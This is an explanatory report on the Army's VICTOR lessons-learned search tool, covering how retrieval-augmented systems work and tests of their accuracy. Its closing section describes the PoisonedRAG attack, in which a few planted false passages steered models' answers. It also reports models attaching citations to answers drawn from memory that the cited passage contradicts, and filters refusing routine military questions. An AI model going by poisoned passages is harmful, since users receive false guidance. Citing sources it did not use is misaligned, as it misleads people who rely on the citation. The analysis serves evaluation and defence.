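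By mid-2005 the forum had about 2,500 members, from an intended audience of more than 23,000 officers in the regular Army alone. Cianciolo and colleagues concluded that the technology was sound but that there was too little activity for the forum to have much effect. This unflattering conclusion is more believable because one of them, Prevou, was the professor who had helped set up the site. They suspected several causes, including the new logins, and thought the loss of the forum's founders was a likely one. They recommended a core group of active members and better facilitation.

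Other forums grew much larger. CALL took them over in September 2010, and *Army Professional Forums reach 250,000 members* (Ackerly, 2012) reports that by January 2012 there were more than 50, with 250,000 members. In 2013 the Army moved 41 of them to milBook, a military social network, which it expected to save CALL about $400,000 a year. *Army organization chooses milBook to reach broader audience* (Sarantinos-Perrin, 2013) reports a CALL official's estimate that 40,000 people used the forums on any given day. The largest group the article names, with 104,000 members, was for personnel staff and offered current guidance, answers to practical questions and promotion lists. This suggests that a forum can attract a very large number of people by helping them with routine work.

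The Army then closed the whole milSuite platform. The U.S. Army's *Army to sunset milSuite platform* (2025) announced that milBook and its related sites would close on April 30, 2025, and that their data would be permanently deleted. Users had to export anything they wanted to keep. The Army acknowledged that no single replacement did everything milSuite had done. Staff had promoted milSuite as an alternative when the Army retired its previous portal, according to the U.S. Army's *Enterprise Services Wraps Up Army Knowledge Online Legacy*.

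The Army therefore helped create its own silos by repeatedly moving soldiers to new systems without transferring everything they had written. VICTOR can't search posts that nobody saved, and it isn't publicly known how many of the old discussions survive. Posts on VICTOR's own forum could be lost too. The Army could let VICTOR's contract lapse in January 2027, and officials haven't said what would then happen to the forum.

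### What better search could fix

Better search could most help people who want a lesson but can't get to it. The JLLIS demonstration is the clearest example, but there were others. In GAO's 1995 audit, Navy staff said they seldom used a database of more than 4,000 unranked reports because they were busy and hadn't learned to search it quickly. An Air Force command with a similar number of lessons received about one request a week. GAO also visited an Air Force unit that didn't know its own command had a lessons database. A single app that accepted ordinary questions could help all of them, provided they knew about it and it listed the most important results first.

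VICTOR could also reduce some of the damage from staff turnover. The Navy's database manager blamed turnover for users' unfamiliarity with the system, and newcomers need less training to type a question than to learn to use a database. But turnover also removes the people who keep a forum going. The Army would need to replace VICTOR's facilitators and regular contributors quickly, which it failed to do with S3-XO.net.

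Search won't help much with lessons that units never report. Thomas and Schultz observed that military organizations often struggle to share failures, especially with outsiders. In 2003 U.S. Joint Forces Command wanted to send a team to collect lessons inside the headquarters directing the invasion of Iraq. To get the team enough access, the head of Joint Forces Command had to assure the headquarters' commander that the team was there only to help and had no hidden agenda. VICTOR may make this reluctance worse. If it flags departures from doctrine, as Reese intends, a sergeant may hesitate to post that his platoon has stopped following a manual. Letting soldiers post anonymously could ease the problem, but it would make their advice harder to judge.

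A search tool also can't make anyone act on the lessons it finds. Erwin's *Massive volumes of 'lessons learned' not put to use* describes a GAO finding that defense planners didn't use lessons consistently, partly because Joint Staff guidance didn't require it. VICTOR could at least help commanders see what needs attention by grouping similar reports from many units. The Navy's database couldn't do this because the Navy screened out reports that resembled earlier ones, which hid how often a problem came up. Someone with authority would still have to choose a problem, pay for the solution and check that it worked.

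Some repeated mistakes may have little to do with a lack of information. A battalion that coordinates its gunfire badly has probably read that it should coordinate it, and its soldiers need practice more than they need more reading. VICTOR is better suited to questions like the one in the April demonstration about configuring electromagnetic warfare equipment, where a soldier who finds the right instructions may be able to do the job.

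## How a system like VICTOR produces a cited answer

Neither the Army nor its vendor has published VICTOR's design. According to IBTimes UK, officials said that VICTOR cites its sources and uses fine-tuned models. This suggests that it combines retrieval with fine-tuning. Systems of this kind work in broadly the same way, though VICTOR may differ at any step.

### Why combine retrieval with fine-tuning

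Retrieval suits VICTOR because, as *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes, knowledge stored only in a model is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning, both for facts a model had already learned and for new ones.

Fine-tuning sometimes works better than retrieval. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), a small model did significantly better on medical exam questions after fine-tuning than with retrieved textbook passages, which did not significantly help. But an exam answer doesn't need a citation, and textbook medicine changes more slowly than drone tactics.

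Fine-tuning can also improve retrieval. A typical system uses an embedding model to find passages and a generator to write the answer. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) tuned the two separately, jointly and in two phases, and got about the same improvement each time (*A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). VICTOR's vendor could, for example, tune the embedding model to match Army abbreviations with their full names.

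### Turning manuals into searchable passages

The system must first convert PDFs, web pages and tables into clean text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping headings, dates and authorship as metadata (labels stored alongside the text). Mistakes at this stage can cause problems much later. If the software loses a manual's date, it can't use the date to rank the manual, and if it scrambles a table, it may put a temperature next to the wrong waiting time.

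VICTOR could connect the Army's existing systems by searching them live or by keeping its own copies. Reese's description of "ingesting" databases suggests it keeps copies, which are faster to search but go out of date when the owner withdraws or corrects the original.

Next, the software splits each document into passages, often of a few hundred words. A bad split can separate an instruction from its warning, or a rule from its exception. Developers can reduce this risk by splitting at section headings, letting neighboring passages overlap, and putting the document's name and section at the top of each passage.

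*Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Singh, 2026) tested these choices with 800 questions about four Indian government documents, three of them civil service rules. The documents are a reasonable stand-in for Army manuals because they are formal and full of exceptions and cross-references. The best combination paired the simplest text extraction method with the splitter that made the most use of headings, and its top ten passages contained about 96% of the required text. Each part's separate performance was a poor guide to how well the parts worked together, so VICTOR's builders would need to test whole combinations on Army documents.

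More than 98% of the required text survived conversion and splitting in that study. Most of the differences came from how well the software ranked the passages afterwards. Old scanned manuals might fare worse.

### Measuring similarity

The embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. One small model, used in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), produces 384 numbers per passage. When a soldier types a question, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the software compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

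cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The top line multiplies each number in q by the matching number in p and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The software keeps the passages with the highest scores, perhaps the top ten.

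A high score shows that two texts cover the same subject, but they may still contradict each other. In an example from *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an office changes a deadline from 30 days to 60, and both versions of the policy score almost identically against a question about the deadline.

Vectors can also blur exact details such as a vehicle's model number, so many systems add a keyword search. In Singh's test, each method did better on two of the four documents. Looking up values in tables and answering questions with a negative were among the hardest tasks for both, which is a concern for manuals full of settings and "do not" warnings.

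Some systems also rewrite the question before searching. Rewriting can turn a soldier's shorthand into the terms a manual uses, but it can also add a condition the soldier never mentioned, such as a particular model of truck.

### An invented question from Alaska

Suppose a soldier newly posted to Alaska asks how long to run an engine heater before starting a truck at minus 40 degrees. The passages, times and scores in this example are made up, and nobody should use them on a real truck.

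Three passages could answer the question, and each gives a different time. The current manual gives 60 minutes, in a section that also covers battery care. A superseded manual gives 30 minutes, in almost the same words as the question. In a forum post from last month, a mechanic in Alaska recommends 90 minutes because trucks at his motor pool wouldn't start after 60.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question be (1, 1, 0), the superseded manual (5, 4, 1), the current manual (4, 3, 2) and the forum post (2, 5, 2). For the superseded manual, the top line is 5 + 4 + 0 = 9 and the bottom line is √2 × √42, or about 9.17, so the similarity is 0.98. The current manual scores 0.92 and the forum post 0.86.

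If the system passes on only the best match, the soldier gets the old answer, 30 minutes. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) states that a model given the wrong passage "will faithfully quote the wrong passage." The citation will still be accurate, because anyone who opens it will find the 30-minute figure in a genuine Army manual.

The Army has replaced its cold-weather manual more than once. According to CIE Hub's *ATTP 3-97.11*, a 2011 manual replaced one from 1968 and was itself replaced in 2016. The Army published its current Arctic manual in February 2025, according to Nieberg's *A new Army manual lays out the ‘arctic determination’* (2025). A note in the U.S. Army's *ATTP 3-97.11/MCRP 3-35.1D* lists the 1968 manual as superseded, but the 1968 manual has no such note because it was printed decades earlier. VICTOR would need to take the note from the newer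 document and attach it to every passage of the older one.

The right document can still refer a soldier to an outdated one. An undated copy of a truck operator's manual, the U.S. Army's *TM 9-2320-392-10-1*, refers drivers to the 1968 manual for ways to prevent cold injuries. If VICTOR's builders simply deleted old manuals, references like this would point to missing documents. A record of which manual replaced which would let the app send the driver to the current one.

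### Adding date, authority and location

Many systems score their best candidates a second time, which is called re-ranking. *A Systems-Level Analysis* found that re-ranking had limited effect when it relied on nearly the same signal as the first search. Re-ranking is more useful when it adds new information, such as whether a document is still in force, who approved it and where it applies.

For the Alaska question, suppose the system calculates:

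total = 0.5 × similarity + 0.2 × in force + 0.2 × authority + 0.1 × location

Approved manuals get 1 for authority and forum posts get 0. The mechanic's post gets 1 for location because it comes from Alaska, while the manuals get 0.5 because they cover cold regions in general.

| Passage | Similarity | In force | Authority | Location | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current manual | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
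| Superseded manual | 0.98 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Forum post | 0.86 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |

The current manual now comes first, but the old one is still just ahead of the forum post. If the system sends only the top two passages to the model, the model will get two contradictory manuals and won't get the mechanic's warning.

Filtering out superseded manuals before ranking would be safer, unless the soldier asks for one. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on software documentation, where different versions of a page score almost alike. A simple filter for the right version brought accuracy to 85.5%, close to the 86.1% of a more elaborate system that mapped how the versions were related. With such a filter, the Alaska model would receive the current manual and the forum post.

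The weights matter as much as the labels. If the builders moved all of authority's weight to location, the forum post would score 0.93 and the current manual 0.81. How much a local mechanic's experience should count against a manual approved for the whole Army is a policy decision, and officials haven't said who will make it for VICTOR.

The post is worth showing alongside approved guidance. *Arctic Winter Conditions Effects on Tactical Field Maintenance* (Jimenez, Banks and Cox, 2022) reported from an Alaska unit that the Army's official maintenance chart made no allowance for extreme cold, although equipment could take 2 to 12 hours to thaw before mechanics could work on it. A system that showed only approved guidance would have hidden that problem from a soldier planning repairs.

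Re-ranking also depends on accurate labels. Suppose a clerk scanned the old manual in August and the software recorded the scanning date as the publication date. The manual would look current, and its total would rise to 0.94, putting it first again. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) reports the same weakness in a re-ranker that favored recent documents. With accurate dates, the re-ranker reduced by 4.6 to 10 percentage points the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned. It helped little without dates, and wrong dates could make it favor the outdated document.

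Sorting by date alone does not solve the problem either, because it can displace more relevant passages, as *When Old Facts Return* (2026) points out. In a search for engine heaters, a post from yesterday about snow chains would rank above every older manual on the subject.

### Filtering by access rights

VICTOR's users will probably have different permissions, so the system needs to check which passages each person may see. Similarity scores can't do this, since a restricted report may be the best match for a question. Stuhlmann and colleagues argue that systems should use strict metadata filters to enforce versions, and the same reasoning applies to permissions.

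The filter should run before any text reaches the model, because a model may repeat anything in its prompt, even text it has been told to keep private. The filter should also run before the software picks the top ten passages. Otherwise restricted passages could take all ten places, and the soldier would get no answer even though a permitted passage ranked eleventh.

Copied databases make access restrictions harder to enforce. If a report's owner restricts it, VICTOR must also restrict its copy and any stored summary. If the filter is too strict, a soldier may get a thin answer without learning that better material exists. The app could tell users to contact the responsible office, but for some subjects even that would reveal too much.

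### Writing the answer and attaching citations

The software now puts the question and the chosen passages into a prompt, usually with instructions to answer only from those passages and to cite a passage for each claim. A good answer to the Alaska question would give the current manual's figure of 60 minutes, then add that a mechanic in Alaska recommends 90 and label that recommendation as coming from an unapproved forum post.

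The model may still leave out or contradict a passage it has received, but most wrong answers may start earlier. In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) examined 1,500 runs of five retrieval systems and found 357 wrong answers. In 71% of those, something had gone wrong in at least one stage before the model wrote the answer. Using a better model to write the answers wouldn't fix those stages.

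A system can also answer correctly when its search has failed. Naveed and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks a company chatbot what "GDPR" stands for. The search misses the relevant document, but the chatbot answers correctly from its training data. The same failure would do more harm if the employee asked about a company procedure that wasn't in that data. VICTOR's testers should therefore check the passages it finds as well as its answers.

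Citations can go wrong in two ways. The model may invent a source, which software can prevent by accepting only citations to passages in the prompt. The model may also cite a real source for a claim it doesn't support, which is harder to catch because a person or program has to check the claim against the source.

Outdated passages are a particular danger at this stage. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, in medicine, law, software and online platforms' policies. They took questions that models had answered correctly without help and added an outdated document. In one comparison, this overturned 30% of one model's correct answers and 37% of another's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The models are older than today's best, so newer ones may do better.

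Telling a model to stick to its sources is a standard way to stop it from making things up, but it also makes an outdated source more harmful, so VICTOR's builders face a dilemma.

Ahmed and colleagues found that models adapted little when given only the relevant dates. When the researchers also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, one large model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and another in at least 47. VICTOR should therefore label an old passage "replaced in 2016", for example, and not just "published in 2011".

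Manuals should be the easiest documents to label. *TimelyRAG* (2026) notes that regulations often include effective dates and amendment dates, while other documents may give no such signals. Forum posts rarely have an expiry date. The mechanic's advice could become wrong when his unit gets a different heater, and he might never correct it.

### Profiles that change with a transfer

The profiles Reese described would update when a soldier transferred to another theater, adding methods for the new area, AFCEA reported. Reese mentioned Alaska and the jungle as examples of conditions the system could take into account.

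In a retrieval system, a profile could supply the location score. Our soldier's question about starting a truck on a cold morning might bring up general advice before the move, but the Arctic manual and the Alaska mechanic's post after it. A soldier who didn't know what to ask about extreme cold would benefit most.

Reese didn't explain whether the update would come from personnel records or from the soldier. Either source could be late, and the soldier needs to read about Alaska before arriving there. Someone in Alaska may also be planning an exercise in the Philippines. A setting for "where this question applies" that is easy to change would solve both problems.

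Too much tailoring could recreate the silos that VICTOR is supposed to remove. A winter lesson from Norway might help a unit in Alaska, but a strict location filter would hide it. It would be better to use location to raise a passage's score without excluding passages from elsewhere. The Army would also have to protect the profiles, since a person's unit, location and recent questions could together reveal what the unit is preparing to do.

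### What a phone needs when the connection is poor

A large model normally runs in a data center, so a phone without a signal can't send it a question. *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (Axios, 2026) reports that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of a new command system during an experiment because of connection problems. Col. Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI projects for the Army, said that computing power and storage were almost unlimited at the strategic level, but that "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story" (Heininger, 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*).

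Searching a few manuals offline should be practical. A 200-word passage takes up about 1 kilobyte, and its vector of 384 numbers takes up about 1.5 kilobytes. A million passages would therefore need roughly 2.5 gigabytes, and a single manual only a few megabytes. The app could use the soldier's profile to download the most relevant manuals before a deployment, then show the original passages when there is no signal.

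Writing an answer offline is harder. A phone can run a small model, but it would drain the battery and probably write less reliable answers than a large one. The medical exam study suggests that fine-tuning might help a small model more than retrieved passages do, but an answer based only on the model's training would lack a dependable citation. A squad leader in the field may be better off reading the paragraph from the manual.

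Offline copies also go out of date. The app would need to show when it last updated and remove withdrawn guidance as soon as it reconnects. It could save a question to send later, but only if the soldier wanted that, because automatic transmission could reveal the unit's position.

In Alaska, the cold also limits the use of devices. Breaking Defense's *Frozen tablets and downed drones* (2026) reported from an exercise there that tablets often cracked at around minus 40, batteries drained quickly, and one soldier got frostbite from exposing a finger to use a device. Nieberg reports that the Arctic manual tells units to prepare soldiers to manage for at least 72 hours without communications or other support. The soldier in the example should look up the heater before leaving the barracks and take a paper copy.

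### Finding where practice departs from doctrine

In the second use, which Reese described, VICTOR would flag where much of the force departs from doctrine so that people can decide whether to change the manual, the training or neither.

The Army already uses AI for a related but simpler task. Seven Army training centers use a tool called AI-Assisted Revisions for Curricula to flag outdated content in training materials, according to the U.S. Army's *PREPARING FOR THE CYBER BATTLESPACE*. Course material and doctrine are both written down, so software can compare them directly, but VICTOR's information about what units actually do would have to come from the units' reports.

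The software would have to match each report to the right passage of doctrine and judge whether the unit departed from it. This is hard because a statement like "We stopped moving in pairs" may describe a deliberate change, a mistake or a response to one unusual piece of ground. Several reports may also describe the same event, so the software couldn't rely on the number of reports to tell how many units were involved.

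The larger problem is that companies that depart from doctrine may report more or less often than those that follow it. Suppose 60 of 200 companies (30%) have stopped using a technique. If half of them report the change, but only a tenth of the other 140 report that they still use it, VICTOR will hold 30 reports of departure and 14 of compliance, an apparent departure rate of 68%. If units that depart from doctrine fear criticism, the reporting rates could be reversed. VICTOR would then hold 6 reports of departure and 70 of compliance, an apparent rate of 8%.

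Both patterns are plausible. Problems and clever new methods are more interesting to write about than routine, but a commander may not want to report that his company ignores a manual. Brigades and below have no standing duty to report, so busy units may not. Some may also lack the people or equipment to report, since many units aren't built to use data, according to the headline of Myers (2026), *The Army wants its units to use more data*.

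Capt. Edward Garibay, lead author of the new Arctic manual, said that Arctic expertise existed only in local procedures that one command passed to the next (U.S. Army, 2024, *Army developing first Arctic doctrine in more than 50 years*). A count across the whole force could miss a local problem even if every unit in Alaska reported it, because those units are a small part of the Army. To find it, VICTOR would need to compare units working in similar conditions, and soldiers' profiles could help with that.

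The Army could get a more reliable percentage by asking a sample of units the same question, or by having observers at training centers record what every visiting unit does. VICTOR could still be useful without that percentage, as long as officials treat its flags as reasons to investigate. Ten detailed reports that a technique is getting soldiers killed in training exercises would justify a closer look, whatever share of the force they represent.

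### When AI helps write the manuals

Doctrine writers already use AI to draft and edit. Lt. Col. Scott McMahan told a reporter that he asks it to simplify prose, or to look for patterns in 10 to 30 reports and then look for related ideas in existing manuals (Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*). The writers may keep little of what it drafts. Stenson reports that they once used a single sentence from three paragraphs an AI tool produced.

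The writers check the output for errors. McMahan said the most common error he and his colleagues saw was an invented source, such as a nonexistent 1994 journal article by a "Colonel Jones." Richard Creed, who directs the doctrine writers, promised that people would review every line for accuracy.

AI-assisted text may therefore enter VICTOR with the authority of an approved manual. This isn't a problem if the text is correct, and clearer prose could make passages easier to find and understand. But VICTOR would rank a mistake that reviewers missed above a forum post correcting it, and later writers might find the mistake there and repeat it.

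It could also make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose an AI tool summarizes the Alaska mechanic's post, a writer puts the 90-minute figure into a draft, and the Army approves the draft. VICTOR could then cite the manual and the post as two sources that agree, although both rest on one mechanic's experience. To prevent this, doctrine writers would need to record which observations support each change, and VICTOR would need to show that record alongside the manual.

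## What tests of comparable systems show about accuracy and security

No test of VICTOR's answers is public, so the nearest evidence comes from tests of other systems. Some are models trained on military manuals, and others are research tools that search a collection and cite what they find. These systems differ too much from VICTOR for their results to predict its error rate, but the tests show where such systems fail. They also show that a citation is a weaker safeguard than Army officials have implied.

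### Knowledge of doctrine

The Army was testing models on its own subjects well before VICTOR. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes TRACLM, a family of small models that Army researchers fine-tuned on more than 4,300 unclassified publications. They also built MilBench, a set of tests that includes 577 multiple-choice questions from West Point and officer courses. TRACLM's score on those questions rose from 31% to 58% to 70% over three versions.

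Fine-tuning explains only part of the rise, because each version also started from a better general model. A general-purpose version of the model behind the third TRACLM scored 61%, so the Army's training may have added about nine points. Meta's Llama 3, a general model of similar size, scored 73% with no Army training. But TRACLM did much better than Llama 3 on some other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence in a military text follows another.

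One of Ruiz and Sell's examples shows that people who know the field can miss a model's mistakes. They asked TRACLM for the eight principles of sustainment (the Army's term for supply and support) and credited it with "perfect recall", but it listed "awareness" where the Army's 2019 sustainment manual has "integration".

Newer specialized models have come closer to the best general ones. EdgeRunner AI, which makes AI for use without a network, trained a 20-billion-parameter model on 1.6 million records drawn from military material. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025), the company's own paper, compares the model with OpenAI's GPT-5 on combat arms, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. The company ran each test at three settings for how long the models reasoned. EdgeRunner's model won three of the 12 comparisons, lost two and tied seven.

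A tie here means only that the test couldn't distinguish the two models. On the 142-question cyber test, EdgeRunner made 39% more errors than GPT-5 at the medium setting, which still counted as a tie. On combat medicine at the highest setting, it made about 70% more errors and lost. The company keeps the questions and absolute scores private for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether tied models both scored well or both scored poorly.

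Park, In and colleagues (2026) report in *SALUTE* that training an 8-billion-parameter model on US military publications and defense news raised its multiple-choice score from 72% to 86%. The trained model beat a general model almost four times its size, but GPT-5 scored 92%. GPT-5 also led on written answers, scoring 72 out of 100 to the trained model's 64.5. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to remove questions that looked invalid.

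Much stronger general models have come out since GPT-5's release in August 2025, but nobody seems to have published a comparison between them and a model trained on military material. On the evidence so far, fine-tuning reliably improves a small model but doesn't reliably make it better than the best large one. For VICTOR, the choice of starting model could matter more than the fine-tuning Miller mentioned.

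### What multiple-choice scores leave out

Models do well on multiple-choice tests, even on legally sensitive subjects. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents 519 questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The 20 models in its results table, mostly small or old, scored between 81% and 95%.

But a multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options. A soldier asking VICTOR how to set a jammer won't list the possible settings. The soldier may also not say which jammer it is, in which case VICTOR should ask. These tests also don't penalize a model for omitting a warning, because the model only has to pick a letter.

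*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including several of the strongest available in the fall of 2026, on a task much closer to staff work. Each model received packets of 10 to 12 documents about invented military crises and had to write a mission analysis, the brief in which a staff sets out the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Another model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that planning experts had written.

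The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of models, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright and 33% of those that needed a planner's judgment. About six in ten failures were omissions. In one packet, a table listed seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times but wrote only "willing regional partners", and a reader who hadn't seen the table would not notice that anything was missing.

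These scores probably understate how well the same models would handle a typical VICTOR question. A soldier who asked which governments were partners would be much more likely to get the list. The researchers also had no briefs by human planners for comparison, and four human experts who graded a sample often disagreed with each other. However, the tested models were given every document, while VICTOR's model will receive only the passages that its search finds, so it could also omit information that the search missed.

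Refusals are a smaller problem, but an awkward one for an army, whose soldiers will ask about violence as part of their job. Johns and colleagues found that a few models declined questions containing words such as "engage", apparently because of filters against violent content. In the planning test, a content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs partway through, all in two of the ten scenarios. VICTOR's testers need to know whether its model has similar problems.

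### How often a citation supports the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations of 14 models, most of them leading models of late 2025 and early 2026. Each model searched the web and wrote reports with links. Another model then opened the linked pages and compared them with the claims. For 12 of the models, at least 94% of the links worked, and the pages were usually on the right subject. But the pages supported the claims in only 24% to 77% of cases, depending on the model.

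Strict scoring accounts for some of this. If a model put one link at the end of a passage, the researchers counted it as the source for every unlinked sentence before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other tests with better results. Accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% in one, and the best system in the other reached 65% for citation quality. These results vary too widely to apply any single figure to VICTOR.

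Models seem to cite sources much less accurately when they read more material. When Onweller and colleagues limited two models to two searches or page visits, about 80% of their cited claims held up. With a limit of 150, the share fell to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17% for GPT-5.4. A question about one setting in one manual should be at the easy end of this range. Summarizing what every brigade has learned about drones is much harder, and the Army has promised that kind of synthesis.

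A model can also answer from memory and then cite a passage it did not use. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for this by changing a fact in the retrieved passages, typically moving a date 18 to 40 years, and asking the question again. If the model still gave the original answer, it must have remembered it from training. Six small open models did this for 1% to 16% of the claims tested. The four larger ones attached a citation to at least 89% of these answers, although the passages now contradicted them.

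Standard software for checking whether a passage supports a claim identified these answers no better than chance, even when it was given the passage that contradicted the claim.

This is a particular risk if VICTOR's vendor trains the model on Army manuals. In the invented engine heater example, the model might have learned the old manual's figure of 30 minutes in training. It could then answer "30 minutes" and cite the new manual, which gives 60. Ordinary software can guard against this for numbers by checking whether the figure in the answer appears in the cited passage and warning the soldier if it doesn't.

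### The parallel with legal research

Lawyers use AI tools much as the Army wants soldiers to use VICTOR. They ask questions about a closed collection of official texts, some of which have replaced others, and need to know which text applies to their case. Two of the largest suppliers of these tools, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, promoted retrieval as a way to prevent most hallucinations.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 questions to three of these suppliers' tools and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, the general chatbot used for comparison. The most accurate tool, from LexisNexis, answered 65% of the questions correctly. The researchers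 chose questions to expose weaknesses, so lawyers may have seen fewer errors in everyday use.

The results are also old. The study first circulated in 2024 and, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, seems to describe earlier versions of the products. No one appears to have repeated it on the current ones. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI found that AI tools matched or beat lawyers on legal research, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But it tested ChatGPT and three smaller companies' tools on 200 questions, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing. The comparison with humans is still valuable, because VICTOR's error rate matters less on its own than compared with what soldiers do now, such as asking a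 colleague who may also be wrong.

A more recent experiment found that the problem persists. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four models, on 317 questions about European data protection law and a French-language civil code. The best system, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported or false claim in 8% of its answers about the civil code and 20% of those about data protection. The worst system did so in nearly half of its answers.

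These rates depend heavily on the counting method. A second method, meant to count only outright contradictions, gave the best system a rate of 17% on the civil code, twice the rate from the first method, which was supposed to be broader.

Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. On data protection, only 1.5% of the best system's claims were unsupported or false, but its answers contained about 18 claims each, so one answer in five included at least one such claim. If the Army sets an accuracy target for VICTOR, it should specify whether the target applies to claims or to whole answers. Keeping VICTOR's answers short would also help.

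Changing only the search method raised GPT-5's rate on data protection from 20% to 36%. Search may also have limited a tactics tool that three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated for *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026). On one question about the weaknesses of an older way of flying in pairs, every pilot gave every model 3 out of 5. The researchers attributed this to the text the search had supplied, since changing the model made no difference.

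Das and colleagues also found that questions typical of legal experts generally led to fewer hallucinations than those typical of officials or ordinary citizens. In a further set of 142 questions, the systems often gave wrong answers when a question rested on a false assumption. Soldiers new to a subject, whom VICTOR should help most, are the most likely to ask such questions. If the testers at the centers of excellence ask only expert questions, their results will overstate VICTOR's accuracy.

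### Sources that conflict or have expired

The legal tools also had trouble with expired sources, as in the invented heater example. Magesh and colleagues describe a LexisNexis answer that applied a legal test for abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had overruled that test in 2022. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that researchers should count such answers as hallucinations, because a source supports a legal claim only if it has authority on the relevant date and in the relevant jurisdiction. The Army could apply the same rule and mark any answer based on a superseded manual as wrong, even if it quotes the manual accurately.

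In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, an outdated document overturned about a third of correct answers, which suggests that this would noticeably affect VICTOR's score. The size of the effect would depend largely on how many superseded manuals are still in the collection.

Two unit reports can also disagree when neither is out of date. The planning packets in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' test included unconfirmed reports and figures that didn't match. Graders penalized particular mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Models made that mistake in 44% of the possible places in the part of the brief that listed known facts. After-action reviews can contain unconfirmed claims too, so VICTOR could easily turn "one company thought the jammer had failed" into "the jammer failed".

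Some models flag a source that appears wrong. In the experiment with altered dates, the largest model did this, and gave both dates, in about a quarter of cases. Smaller models almost never did. These warnings help if the passage contains a mistake, but if a manual has just changed, the model may flag the new figure because it learned the old one in training.

### 2,000 wrong answers a month

If soldiers asked VICTOR 100,000 questions a month and 2% of the answers were wrong, it would give 2,000 wrong answers a month, or more than 60 a day. The question count and error rate are invented, and a 2% error rate would be much better than most of the results above.

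The harm depends on which questions VICTOR gets wrong, because a wrong drug dose could kill someone and most other mistakes could not. The dangerous questions may also be harder. Suppose that, out of 100,000 questions, 90,000 are routine and VICTOR gets 1% of them wrong, while the other 10,000 concern medicine, weapons or vehicle safety and it gets 11% wrong. That makes 900 routine errors and 1,100 dangerous ones. The overall error rate is 2%, but more than half of the errors are in the tenth of the questions where they do the most damage.

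If VICTOR retrieves the wrong passage about a setting, it may give the same wrong answer to every unit that asks, perhaps just before the same operation, whereas a sergeant who misremembers the setting may mislead only one platoon. But a shared error is easier to fix, because once someone reports it, staff can correct the passage for everybody and, if they have kept records, warn the people who received the answer.

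A small test couldn't establish an error rate like 2%. With four wrong answers to 200 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%, or 800 to 5,000 wrong answers a month. With 100 wrong answers to 5,000 questions, the range narrows to roughly 1,600 to 2,400 a month. The Army would need a separate large sample of dangerous questions, because an ordinary sample would contain few of them.

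### False documents and an open forum

The errors described so far were accidental, but someone could also plant a false document for VICTOR to find. Zou and colleagues tested this kind of attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2024) by adding five false passages for each targeted question to a collection of millions of texts. The models then gave the answer the researchers wanted about 90% of the time.

The size of the collection offered little protection, because retrieval compares passages on the same subject. A false passage about a particular radio competes only with the genuine passages about that radio. The researchers knew the questions in advance and wrote passages to match, which a real attacker might find harder. The models they tested are also old, and newer ones may be less likely to accept false passages. Even so, the result suggests that the Army can't rely on a large number of good documents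 to prevent a few bad ones from affecting answers.

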